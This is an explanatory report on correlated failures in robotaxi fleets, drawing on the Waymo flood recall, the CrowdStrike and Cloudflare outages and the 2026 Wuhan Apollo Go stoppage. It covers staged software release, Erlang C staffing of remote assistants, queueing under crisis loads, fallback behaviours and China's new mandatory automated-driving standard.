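On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down but still drove into floodwater too deep to cross on a Texas road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, according to ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles across two generations of its driving system because their shared software could let them drive onto flooded roads, according to a letter from the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

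Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that an estimated 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A fault in the driving software is in every car that runs it, whereas a bad batch of brake hoses might affect a few cars in a hundred. The recall describes an incident with only one car because a shared fault has no effect until something triggers it, and few of the others would have met deep water on a fast road that day. A mass failure requires both a shared fault and a trigger that reaches many cars at once.

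A November storm caused wider problems. On the morning of the 18th, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco, and a Waymo stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few usable lanes, as Barmann reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Some drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get past. One passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times while crossing the city. Another sat on Fell Street for half an hour while three specialists tried to move the car remotely, according to Slashdot's digest of local reports, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

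Waymo had followed the forecast and already reduced the number of cars on the road. It paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Five days later, it paused all service in the city at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived, as Barmann noted in *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

This is weaker evidence than the blackout. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that "several" cars caused jams, and Waymo has not published a count. Human drivers had trouble with the water too. Still, cars with the same software stopped at water in different parts of the city on the same morning, as one would expect if they shared a weakness.

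The error was also the reverse of the one in April, when the car went into the water. That spring, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps as an interim remedy, and every affected car had the change by 20 April. It is unknown whether later software changes made the cars too hesitant in November, but correcting one kind of error often produces more of the opposite kind.

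### How one file can stop a fleet

An update can also introduce a shared fault suddenly. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers' computers a small data file to help the software recognise a new kind of attack. The file relied on 21 items of input, but the program supplied only 20. When it looked for the missing item, the program read memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not reliably download the correction, and technicians had to repair them one by one.

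Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its machines use a regularly updated file to tell human visitors from automated ones. That morning engineers changed the permissions on a database, which unintentionally made the query that builds the file return duplicate entries. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, so the software failed and websites around the world showed error pages. Most traffic recovered after about three hours, once engineers stopped making new files and sent out an old one.

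Cloudflare's system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and because the permission change had reached only part of the database, some of the new files were good. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack at first. Managers of a robotaxi fleet could make the same mistake during a storm by blaming the weather for stops that a bad file had caused.

Neither company was releasing a new program. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program gradually, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. This didn't protect them, because CrowdStrike sent data files to everyone at once, whatever version they had chosen. A robotaxi operator has many files like these, including map corrections, no-go areas and weather limits. They seem too minor for a full test, and they reach the whole fleet quickly.

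### Staged release and rollback

The standard defence is staged release: sending a change to a small part of the fleet first and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. An operator might start with ten cars that have staff aboard, then move to 1% of the fleet and then 10%, waiting at each step. At every stage it compares cars that have the change with cars that don't, in the same streets on the same day. Otherwise it could blame the update for problems caused by rain, or miss a bad update because the afternoon was quiet.

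Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a change makes one car in 100 stop each day, a stage of 100 cars has a 63% chance of at least one such stop within a day, and a stage of 300 has a 95% chance. Rarer faults take more cars or more days to detect. Each stage should also include different cities and both generations of hardware, since a fault may affect only some of them.

CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost as soon as they loaded it, so a first stage lasting ten minutes would have revealed the problem. But the mismatch between 21 inputs and 20 had been in the software since February. It had done no harm because earlier files didn't use the extra input, so a staged release in February would not have caught it. Staging would also miss a fault that appears only in a flood or a blackout if neither happens during the release. Staged release therefore protects a fleet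 well against updates that fail at once, but operators need simulations and deliberate tests to look for faults that appear only in a crisis.

Automatic rollback returns units to the previous software version when a measure such as the rate of stops passes a limit, which saves the time people would spend arguing about whether the problem is real. But a unit must still be able to receive the command, and the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed often could not. So each unit should store the last good version locally and return to it without instructions if the new one repeatedly fails to start. A car would normally have to park before changing its driving software, so rollback can't free a car that is stuck in a live lane. The operator also has to keep testing that the old version works with the current maps and services.

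### Diversity against uniformity

Staged release eventually puts the whole fleet on one version. A more radical remedy is to run different models in different cars. Suppose the invented fleet of 1,000 runs two models on 500 cars each, and each model has its own common failures at the earlier rate. Half the fleet would then stop about once every 11 years, and the whole fleet would almost never stop at once. The average number of stopped cars would stay the same.

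The exchange is worthwhile if harm grows faster than the number of cars that stop. The San Francisco blackout suggests that it does, because Waymo's staff kept up with early requests for help and fell behind only when the requests multiplied. Two stoppages of 500 cars, years apart, would probably do less damage than one of 1,000.

The measurements on language models suggest that, in practice, two models would share some failures. Nuclear plants have had the same problem with machinery. They use pumps with different kinds of drive so that one fault won't disable them all, but in 1998 failed packing caused both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps to fail at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, according to NRC records. Many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, but ordinary training often doesn't produce that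 variety unless developers aim for it.

Diversity also costs money and somewhat reduces everyday safety. The operator has to test two models, correct two sets of faults and train its staff to expect two kinds of behaviour, and each model learns from fewer cars. If the second model drives worse, passengers get protection against a rare event but face more crashes in ordinary weeks. Using the second model only as a checker is cheaper but less effective than it sounds. When Kim and colleagues had one language model mark another's answers, the marker tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

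Most robotaxi operators should probably keep one driving model and diversify the layers around it. Checking two phone companies whose masts have separate backup power, or two cloud regions, takes far less work than checking two models. Leaving a tenth of the cars on the previous release for a few extra weeks takes even less, but it doesn't protect against faults that both releases contain. Fleets of language-model agents can also assign different roles to copies of the same model, which takes little work. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. More randomness in the answers reduced ρ further, to 0.21, but it made the model noticeably less accurate, and such randomness would be unsuitable for driving.

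Urgent fixes are the hardest case. When every car may drive into floodwater, releasing a fix slowly leaves most of the fleet dangerous for days, so some risk is justified to release it faster. But a fix sent to all units at once can also make them all fail together. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its large outage, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole. Its engineers switched off an internal testing tool through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. The change exposed an old bug, and about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for roughly 25 minutes.

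Even in an emergency, an operator can usually take ten minutes to send a change to a few dozen cars first. It can also reserve the fastest route for simple orders that it has rehearsed, such as closing an area or accepting no new trips, and use a slower route for anything that changes how the cars drive. Waymo's marking of a blacked-out region doesn't fit either route well, because it has to arrive quickly but also changes what cars do at junctions. If Waymo marked a district by mistake, every car there would be less likely to request help at a signal it could not read.

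## Staffing the people who help the machines

All the cars in a fleet also share one pool of remote assistants, and an operator can't copy people as it copies software. It has to choose how many to put on duty before it knows how many requests will come. Call centres have long had the same problem, and their staffing calculations work well for robotaxis on an ordinary day. The calculations fail in a crisis because many cars need help for the same reason at the same time.

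### The ordinary calculation

The calculation starts with the offered load, which is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time. If a fleet sends 600 requests an hour and each takes an assistant one minute, the offered load is 600 × 1/60 = 10, so ten assistants would be busy on average. A staff of ten would be too small, though, because requests bunch up by chance and there would be no spare capacity to clear the resulting queues.

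The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the effect of this bunching for telephone exchanges in 1917. His Erlang C formula gives the probability P that a new request has to wait, for an offered load A and N assistants:

P = X / (S + X)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!

X = (A^N / N!) × N/(N − A)

The terms of S are the relative chances that 0, 1, 2, and so on up to N − 1 assistants are busy. X is the relative chance that all N are busy, so P is the share of the time when no assistant is free.

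With a load of 10, 16 assistants keep P just under 6%. If the load quadruples to 40, 52 assistants keep it just under 5%. The spare staff only double, from 6 to 12, because chance fluctuations grow with the square root of the load. Four separate centres with a load of 10 each would therefore need 64 people to do the work that one pooled centre does with 52.

With this method, a fairly small staff could support an enormous fleet. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considered a scenario in which every vehicle in the United States drove itself, with about 12 million on the road at any moment. Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours of driving. On those assumptions, only about 2,500 operators would be busy at an average moment. The rest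 presumably fill the other shifts and cover busier hours.

Goodall studied lockdowns, in which a government keeps people off the roads during an emergency. The government could stop driverless cars by jamming their radio links or closing roads on their digital maps. Boston alone would have about 147,000 vehicles on the road at an average moment. If all of them needed help at once, the whole country's 19,072 operators, all on duty, could answer a five-minute question from every car in about 40 minutes. But if the cars could no longer drive themselves, each would need an operator for its whole journey, and about 128,000 would not have one.

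The estimate for ordinary days is also uncertain. It assumes one request for help per 397 hours, which is the rate at which Waymo's driving system disengaged during testing in California in 2018, but a disengagement is not the same as a request for help. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reported intervening about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The letter called the reason for the difference unclear, but the official count probably leaves out most routine questions. If every car needed one minute of help per hour, Goodall's load would be about 200,000 instead of 2,500.

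### How many assistants operators have

In February and March 2026, seven American operators answered Senator Markey's questions about their remote staff. The published letters begin with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from the driverless-truck company Aurora. Only Waymo gave a headcount, reporting about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. By October its fleet had grown to about 4,000, so the same number of assistants would mean one for every 57.

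That ratio includes cars that were parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. The 70 assistants include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 were free for routine questions.

The other six companies disclosed little beyond where their assistants work. Tesla's are in Austin and Palo Alto, Motional's in Las Vegas, and Aurora's in Texas and Pittsburgh. May Mobility, which supplies driverless vehicles for local transit, employs "a relatively small number" in Ann Arbor. Nuro and Zoox said theirs are in the United States but didn't name a city.

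None of the seven disclosed how often its cars request help, so outsiders cannot calculate the offered load for any of them. Waymo and May Mobility claimed confidentiality for these figures. Waymo also withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios by city or shift, though it said in its letter that it plans staffing from request rates for each city and time of day.

Markey also asked for the average and worst-case time between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it. Waymo put its average time to a full answer at "a matter of seconds" and gave no worst case. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but these figures cover only the delay in the connection and leave out the time a car waits for an assistant to become free, which matters most in a crisis.

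### Why the calculation fails in a crisis

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. This is nearly true on a normal day, because a car that needs help with roadworks in Phoenix has no connection with one stuck behind a lorry in Los Angeles. But a blackout, a flood or a bad software file makes hundreds of cars request help within minutes for the same reason.

Suppose a fleet still sends 600 requests an hour, but in batches of 100 every ten minutes. The offered load is still 10, so Erlang C still recommends 16 assistants. They take the first 16 requests at once, and the other 84 cars wait, the last of them for six minutes. The staff then have nothing to do until the next batch, so they are busy only 62% of the time, and a manager who looked at that average would conclude that the centre was overstaffed. To start on every car within a minute, the centre would need 50 assistants for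 batches of 100, or 100 assistants for batches of 200.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) proved in *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* that staff must grow in direct proportion to batch size just to keep waiting from becoming nearly certain. When requests arrive separately, chance highs and lows partly cancel out, so pooling saves staff. Requests in a batch arrive at the same moment, so doubling the batch size doubles the peak. If batches become both larger and more frequent, pooling still saves some staff, but less than usual.

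They also tried two shortcuts a manager might take. Putting the average request rate into the ordinary formula gave far too few staff. Calculating the staff needed for single requests and multiplying by the batch size gave too many, because it ignored the benefit of everyone working from one queue.

Daw and colleagues were thinking of remote assistance for driverless cars, where a single car might send a batch of possible next moves to several people for review. Their result also applies to a citywide emergency, because they showed that a fast enough burst of separate requests behaves like a batch. The journal version, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2025), keeps the proportional rule but tests it on Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City instead. The tracing agency had benefited from staffing above national recommendations, and might have done better still by smoothing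 the flow of cases to its tracers. A robotaxi operator can also smooth some of its requests, for example by recalling cars in waves, but it can't control when traffic lights fail.

Erlang C also assumes the average request rate is known. Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010) showed in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* that the square-root rule fails when uncertainty about the rate outweighs random bunching. At a load of 40, bunching typically moves the load by about 16%, while an operator's forecast for an earthquake could easily be wrong by several hundred percent.

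The assistants' workload can also rise because the cars resolve fewer requests on their own. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, so assistants ordinarily have much less work than the number of requests suggests. Suppose the cars normally resolve nine requests in ten. If a crisis leaves them unable to resolve any, the assistants have ten times as much work, even with no increase in requests. An alarm based only on the number of requests would miss this, so the operator should also track how many the cars resolve themselves.

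### A fleet of 800 cars

A batch describes the first minutes after an earthquake well. In the December 2025 blackout, however, requests kept coming for hours, so a different calculation fits better. Erlang C assumes an endless supply of callers, but a fleet has a fixed number of cars, and a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. Queueing theorists call a model that accounts for this a finite-source model. *Rostering staff at a mathematics support service using a finite-source queueing model* (Gillard, Knight and colleagues, 2015) applies one in a much less urgent setting.

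A hypothetical fleet has 800 cars. Each car requests help five times per hour of driving and stops until it gets an answer. Forty assistants each take one minute per request, so together they can answer 2,400 an hour. With all 800 cars moving, the fleet would send 4,000 requests an hour, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the rate falls as the queue grows. The queue stops growing when 480 cars are still moving, because they send 2,400 requests an hour (480 × 5), which the assistants can just handle.

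The other 320 cars are stopped. Assistants are helping 40 of them, and 280 are in the queue. Since 2,400 cars an hour get an answer and drive off, each stop lasts 320/2,400 of an hour, or eight minutes, seven of them spent in the queue.

In general, with F cars, N assistants who each answer μ requests an hour, and r requests an hour from each moving car, an overloaded fleet settles at:

stopped cars = F − Nμ/r

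length of each stop = stopped cars / Nμ

| Requests per moving car per hour | Assistants | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | about 26 | about 1 minute |
| 4 | 40 | about 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 40 | about 320 | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 40 | about 500 | 12.5 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | about 560 | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 75 | a little over 60 | about 1 minute |

At two requests an hour the queue almost disappears, and assistants are helping nearly all of the 26 or so stopped cars. Long queues start abruptly at a little over three. An operator whose cars send two requests an hour could go for years without seeing a queue, then have 200 cars stopped when the rate doubles.

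The queue also builds quickly. If the rate jumps straight to five, about half of the 320 cars have stopped within eight or nine minutes, and over 90% within half an hour. By then, stopped cars may be blocking others, which can push the request rate higher. Cars that repeat unanswered requests would also add to the load.

The usual performance measures would not show this problem. Waymo assesses its assistants by correctness and handling time, and in this example every answer could be correct and take exactly a minute while two-fifths of the fleet stood still. Motional also measures how long a request takes to reach a person, which would show it immediately.

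The fleet in the example is about as large as the one in the San Francisco outage zone, but the request rates are guesses because Waymo has not published its rates. The model also leaves out the cars' ability to resolve some requests themselves.

### Adding people

The obvious remedy is to keep more assistants on duty. About 75 would be enough for the invented fleet, nearly twice the 40 it has. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to make sure operators have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

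A permanent reserve is expensive. Bassamboo and colleagues recommend choosing its size the way a newspaper seller decides how many copies to order before knowing how many will sell, by weighing the cost of unsold papers against lost sales. If a crisis comes one day in 1,000, an extra assistant is worth employing only if the loss from being one person short that day is at least about 1,000 times the cost of an idle day. People outside the company, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, bear much of that loss. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore hire too few assistants, which is a good argument for Cummings's proposal.

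Staff on call at home are cheaper and can help even if they log in late. If 35 more assistants logged in half an hour after the rate jumped, the queue would clear in about ten minutes. But home staff need power and an internet connection, so they shouldn't all live in the city the fleet serves. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, its work passes automatically to another. A worldwide pool copes well with a disaster in one city but less well with a storm or software fault that affects several.

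Cross-trained staff have other jobs but can switch to answering requests. Interiano told Markey that Aurora has trained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. These people already understand the vehicles. However, Motional's course takes about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months, so a company can't assign its office staff to the work at short notice.

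Waymo also certifies assistants separately for each type of request, and its system sends a request only to someone certified for it. The total headcount can therefore overstate how many people are available to answer a particular request. If only 20 of the 40 assistants in the example could answer questions about dark traffic lights, 560 cars would stop. The most experienced assistants deal with the police and arrange towing, so moving them to routine questions creates a shortage there.

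A long crisis also wears assistants out. May Mobility gives its assistants ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, and Waymo encourages tired ones to log out. Both rules are sensible, but they reduce the number of assistants available when there are already too few. If all 40 assistants kept working but slowed from 60 to 75 seconds per request, the number of stopped cars would rise from 320 to 416.

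### Answering one question for many cars

In a blackout, hundreds of cars may need much the same question answered. An assistant who confirms that the lights at one junction are out could answer it for every car that arrives there in the next ten minutes. If shared answers dealt with half the requests in the example, the rate would fall from five an hour to 2.5, and the queue would nearly disappear without any new staff. Waymo applies the same idea to a whole district when it marks blacked-out regions.

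Sharing an answer between cars also spreads any mistake in it. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. If the operator had shared that answer, every car arriving behind the bus might have done the same. A shared answer can also go out of date, for instance when a police officer starts directing traffic.

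Operators can limit this risk by sharing facts that are true for every car at a place, such as a power outage at a junction, but never permission to move, because whether it is safe to cross depends on the car and the moment. Shared facts should also expire after a few minutes unless someone confirms them again.

### Which car to help first

If requests still exceed the staff's capacity, the operator has to decide which to answer first. Answering them in order of arrival is simple, but a car in front of a fire station could then wait behind one parked safely at the kerb. Ranking requests by the harm each stopped car is doing adds little to the wait for less urgent ones. If one request in ten in the example is urgent and goes straight to the front, those cars hardly wait at all, and the wait for the others rises from seven minutes to just under eight.

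The more requests staff mark as urgent, the longer the rest wait. If they mark half as urgent, those cars still get an answer within seconds, but the wait for the others doubles to about 14 minutes. The ranking also depends on information the car may not have, such as an ambulance's route. It has to change over time, because a car that was harmless at five o'clock may have a bus stuck behind it at ten past. Unless the ranking also takes into account time already spent waiting, a low-ranked car could stand for hours with a passenger inside.

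Cars that block each other need a different rule. Suppose five robotaxis are waiting nose to tail for help, and only the front one has room to move. If assistants start at the back, they give four useless answers before they free the first car. The other four cars then send new requests, and if the staff keep working in the same order, they need 15 answers to clear the line instead of the five they would need starting from the front. Giving the whole group to one assistant, who can see every car's position, avoids this.

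But a group of stuck cars doesn't always have a front car. Three cars at a junction may block one another in a circle, or a human driver may be in the middle of the line. One of the robotaxis may then have to reverse, which most remote assistants can't make it do. Tesla's assistants can take over a car and drive it slowly. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training. Otherwise, someone has to go to the scene.

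A car's software may also reject an assistant's advice. Smith speculated that cars in the December blackout may have rejected everything the assistants could suggest. That probably wasn't common, since over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on. But if cars in the example rejected half of the answers and had to request help again, 40 assistants would free only as many cars as 20 normally do. An assistant should therefore pass a car on to a specialist or a retrieval crew after two or three rejections.

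### Reducing the number of requests

The cheapest remedy is for cars to need less help. At Motional, getting round unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all requests, so they don't show how far the total fell. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen materially, but didn't give a number.

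An operator can also reduce requests for help by taking cars off the road. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the example, 480 of the 800 cars in service are moving. If the operator had parked 280 cars beforehand, nearly 480 of the remaining 520 would still be moving, and the rest of the fleet would be at the kerb instead of in traffic lanes. The operator has to act early, though, because cars may need help to reach a parking place once the streets are jammed.

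Making cars request help less often carries a more serious risk, because some will proceed when they should have asked. If each of the 800 cars goes from five requests an hour to two, the fleet makes up to 2,400 more decisions an hour without a human check. If the car should have waited in one in 1,000 of those cases, two or three cars an hour would enter a junction when they shouldn't. That may still be better than hundreds of stopped cars blocking ambulances, but one such error could kill a pedestrian.

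Operators can choose which requests to drop by checking how often assistants disagreed with the car's plan. If assistants approved the plan 9,999 times out of 10,000 at dark traffic lights, their check added little. But nearly all those approvals will come from ordinary days, when one light had failed and other drivers were behaving normally. Operators should therefore judge blackouts separately, using simulations and the few records they have, and keep the check wherever pedestrians are crossing or other drivers are ignoring the rules.

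Improvements in everyday driving can also leave an operator with too few staff for a crisis. Waymo expects its request rate to keep falling and told Markey that staffing levels "will change accordingly". That makes sense for normal days, but a crisis may bring back the requests that better software had eliminated. If the operator in the example halved its staff to 20 because everyday requests had halved, and a blackout then pushed the rate back up to five an hour, 560 cars would be stopped instead of 320, and each would wait 28 minutes.

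## Choosing what a unit does when no help comes

However many assistants an operator employs, some cars in a crisis will get no answer because the queue is too long or the radio link is down. The operator has to decide in advance what those cars do next. While the link works, the operator can still change that decision and send every car a new order, as Waymo did in San Francisco. A car without a link can only follow its onboard rules, which are the same for every car in the fleet.

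### Five things a car can do

The simplest option for a car that gets no help is to stop in its lane. This takes only brakes, hazard lights and a little power, so it works even when most of the car's computers have failed. But if 500 cars stopped at random places in a district of 1,000 blocks, about 390 blocks would have at least one stopped car, and an ambulance crossing ten blocks would have more than a 99% chance of meeting at least one. The ambulance could get round many of them, but not on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides.

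Pulling over does less harm but needs more equipment. The car must have working sensors and steering, a stored map of where it may stop, and software that can judge a gap at the kerb by itself. Kerb space also runs out. If each block has 30 parking spaces and a tenth are free, 500 cars would fill the free spaces on about 170 blocks. Cars that found no space nearby would circle, double-park or stop at a bus stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published incidents, describes driverless cars in Austin, Texas, that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 but still partly blocked traffic, including at one ramp.

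A car can also finish its trip and accept no more. To do this, it needs the whole route and map on board, enough charge, and the ability to handle every junction on the way. Because trips end at different times, the cars don't all look for parking at once, and no one has to coordinate them. If 500 cars are on 20-minute trips that began at different times, about 25 arrive each minute. The danger is that a car with no link can't learn that its destination is on fire.

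Leaving the area suits a local hazard such as a chemical leak, provided the car knows where the hazard is and has a stored route out. When a junction's traffic lights are dead, very roughly 500 cars an hour can get through from each lane. If 500 robotaxis left by the same lane, they would fill it for an hour, possibly while residents were trying to get out too. Splitting the cars evenly among four exits would cut that to about 15 minutes at each.

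The remaining option is to keep driving under stricter limits, for example at lower speed, off the motorway and without left turns across traffic. This requires everything on the car except the link to be working. Five hundred slow cars would delay other drivers but wouldn't block the lanes. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) mention research on such modes, which let a car with reduced abilities keep driving in easier conditions. An operator would want a time limit on this, since it can't recall the car while the link is down.

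Most operators would probably combine several of these, with a stop in the lane as the last resort. Software agents have similar options. An agent that loses contact with its human approver while moving a company's files can freeze halfway, finish the current batch, undo it, or continue with read-only work. If 500 agents freeze halfway, they may leave 500 sets of files locked or inconsistent, even though freezing looks like the safest option.

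### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking traffic, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff. In a briefing early the next day, police reported no injuries and said they suspected a system failure.

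Police said the cause was still under investigation, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet that the failure had affected at least 100 cars.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a Baidu robotaxi on a raised section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when it stopped abruptly. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the booking app still showed the trip as active and that customer service did not answer. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

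凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time. Apollo Go's customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, and its rescue staff were very slow to arrive. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Later press reports are more definite about the cause than the police were. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the stoppage, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered their programmed response to danger, which is to stop where they are. It gives no source for this. 凤凰网科技 instead blamed a failure of the cloud system itself, which can happen while the radio link still works. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software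 because so many cars stopped together. This is a reasonable guess, but a bad configuration file can also stop many cars at once.

Lu's experience gives the theory some support. The car left the main carriageway once the in-car emergency system responded, so it could still drive and apparently only needed an instruction. If the emergency button relied on the same cloud service as the cars, one failure would explain both the stopped cars and the failed calls.

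The number of cars that stopped is harder to explain. Apollo Go already had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, according to Caixin. If all of them had lost contact at nine in the evening, more than 100 would probably have stopped. Perhaps the failure reached only part of the fleet, or many cars stopped where nobody complained. Neither Baidu nor the police appear to have published a fuller explanation.

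Apollo Go suspended rides throughout Wuhan on 1 April, its customer service confirmed to Chinese media, although the same customer service had told Wang that operations were back to normal. By the end of the month, the authorities had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences across the industry, barred companies from adding driverless vehicles to their fleets and called for a review, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

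In July, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks, according to 数智研究社. Later that month, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxi authorisations were in force again. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, four months after a fault that lasted one evening had closed the service.

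### China's mandatory standard

China was already writing a binding safety standard for automated driving when the Wuhan cars stopped. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began the work in 2025 and opened a draft for public comment from 17 to 24 June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft requires the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own systems rather than leave the problem to remote staff, 数智研究社 reported.

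The authorities approved the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It turns a recommended standard from 2024 into a legal condition for selling vehicles with L3 or L4 automated driving systems, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

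The standard applies to two levels of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself but may require the person at the wheel to take over, whereas a Level 4 car has to manage without anyone. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 3 car that can't continue should aim to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car should meet what Sun called a higher requirement and aim for a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic. Ji Xuehong, an academic who studies the car industry, told 经济参考报, in *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), that the standard makes cars pull over instead of stopping in the road.

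The June draft makes an exception for a system that has failed completely, which may stop safely in its own lane, according to 差评's *开车可以不系安全带了？* (2026), a popular guide to the text. This is sensible, because a car that can't steer can't reach the kerb. If the press accounts are right, the exception would not obviously cover the Wuhan stops, because losing a radio link is not a complete failure of the car.

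It is less clear how an inspector will treat a car that tries to reach a safe area but stops in a lane. A track test with one car also won't show whether 100 of them can find room at the same kerb. For some functions, the draft sets a target of no more than ten failures in a billion hours, 差评 reports. At that rate, 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have one such failure in about 1,000 days. But the target covers faults in a car's own equipment, so it is little help in estimating how often a cloud service shared by all 10,000 would fail.

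Shanghai's new rules for driverless cars on trial there go further. They require the operator to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). They also require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval. Either ratio is many times Waymo's. That many officers would probably have kept up with the requests in the San Francisco blackout, but they can't help a car they can't connect to. The 15-minute rule covers that case, but a crew can hardly deal with more than one car in that time, so a stoppage like Wuhan's would take roughly 100 crews.

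### Does any stop count as safe?

The disagreement about Wuhan and San Francisco is partly about the definition of a "minimal risk condition". J3016, the standard for levels of automation published by the engineering society SAE International, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road can meet that definition.

Smith has argued for years that the definition should set a minimum standard a stop must meet before it counts. For Smith, a car's level depends on what it does while it waits for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith accepts it as Level 4. If it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith considers Level 3 arguably the better label. That label would be awkward for a robotaxi company, because Level 3 assumes that a person is ready to take over.

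Smith also regrets that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". The new term would be weaker, since almost any stop mitigates some risk.

It is hard to write a minimum rule that a car can always meet. A car whose steering failed in a tunnel would break the rule "never stop in a live lane" whatever it did. Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids this problem but is hard to apply during a major disruption, when human drivers also sit in blocked junctions. A workable rule might forbid a car to stop in a live lane while it can still reach a better place. China's standard comes close to this, and engineers can test it by cutting a working car's communications link and watching where it goes.

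Kröger and Brettin point out that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unacceptable. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make such a stop, including hardware faults, flash ice, interference by passengers and the loss of a radio connection, even briefly in a dead spot. A car that has lost only its signal can therefore end up in the same state as one with a failed sensor, even though it has lost none of its ability to drive.

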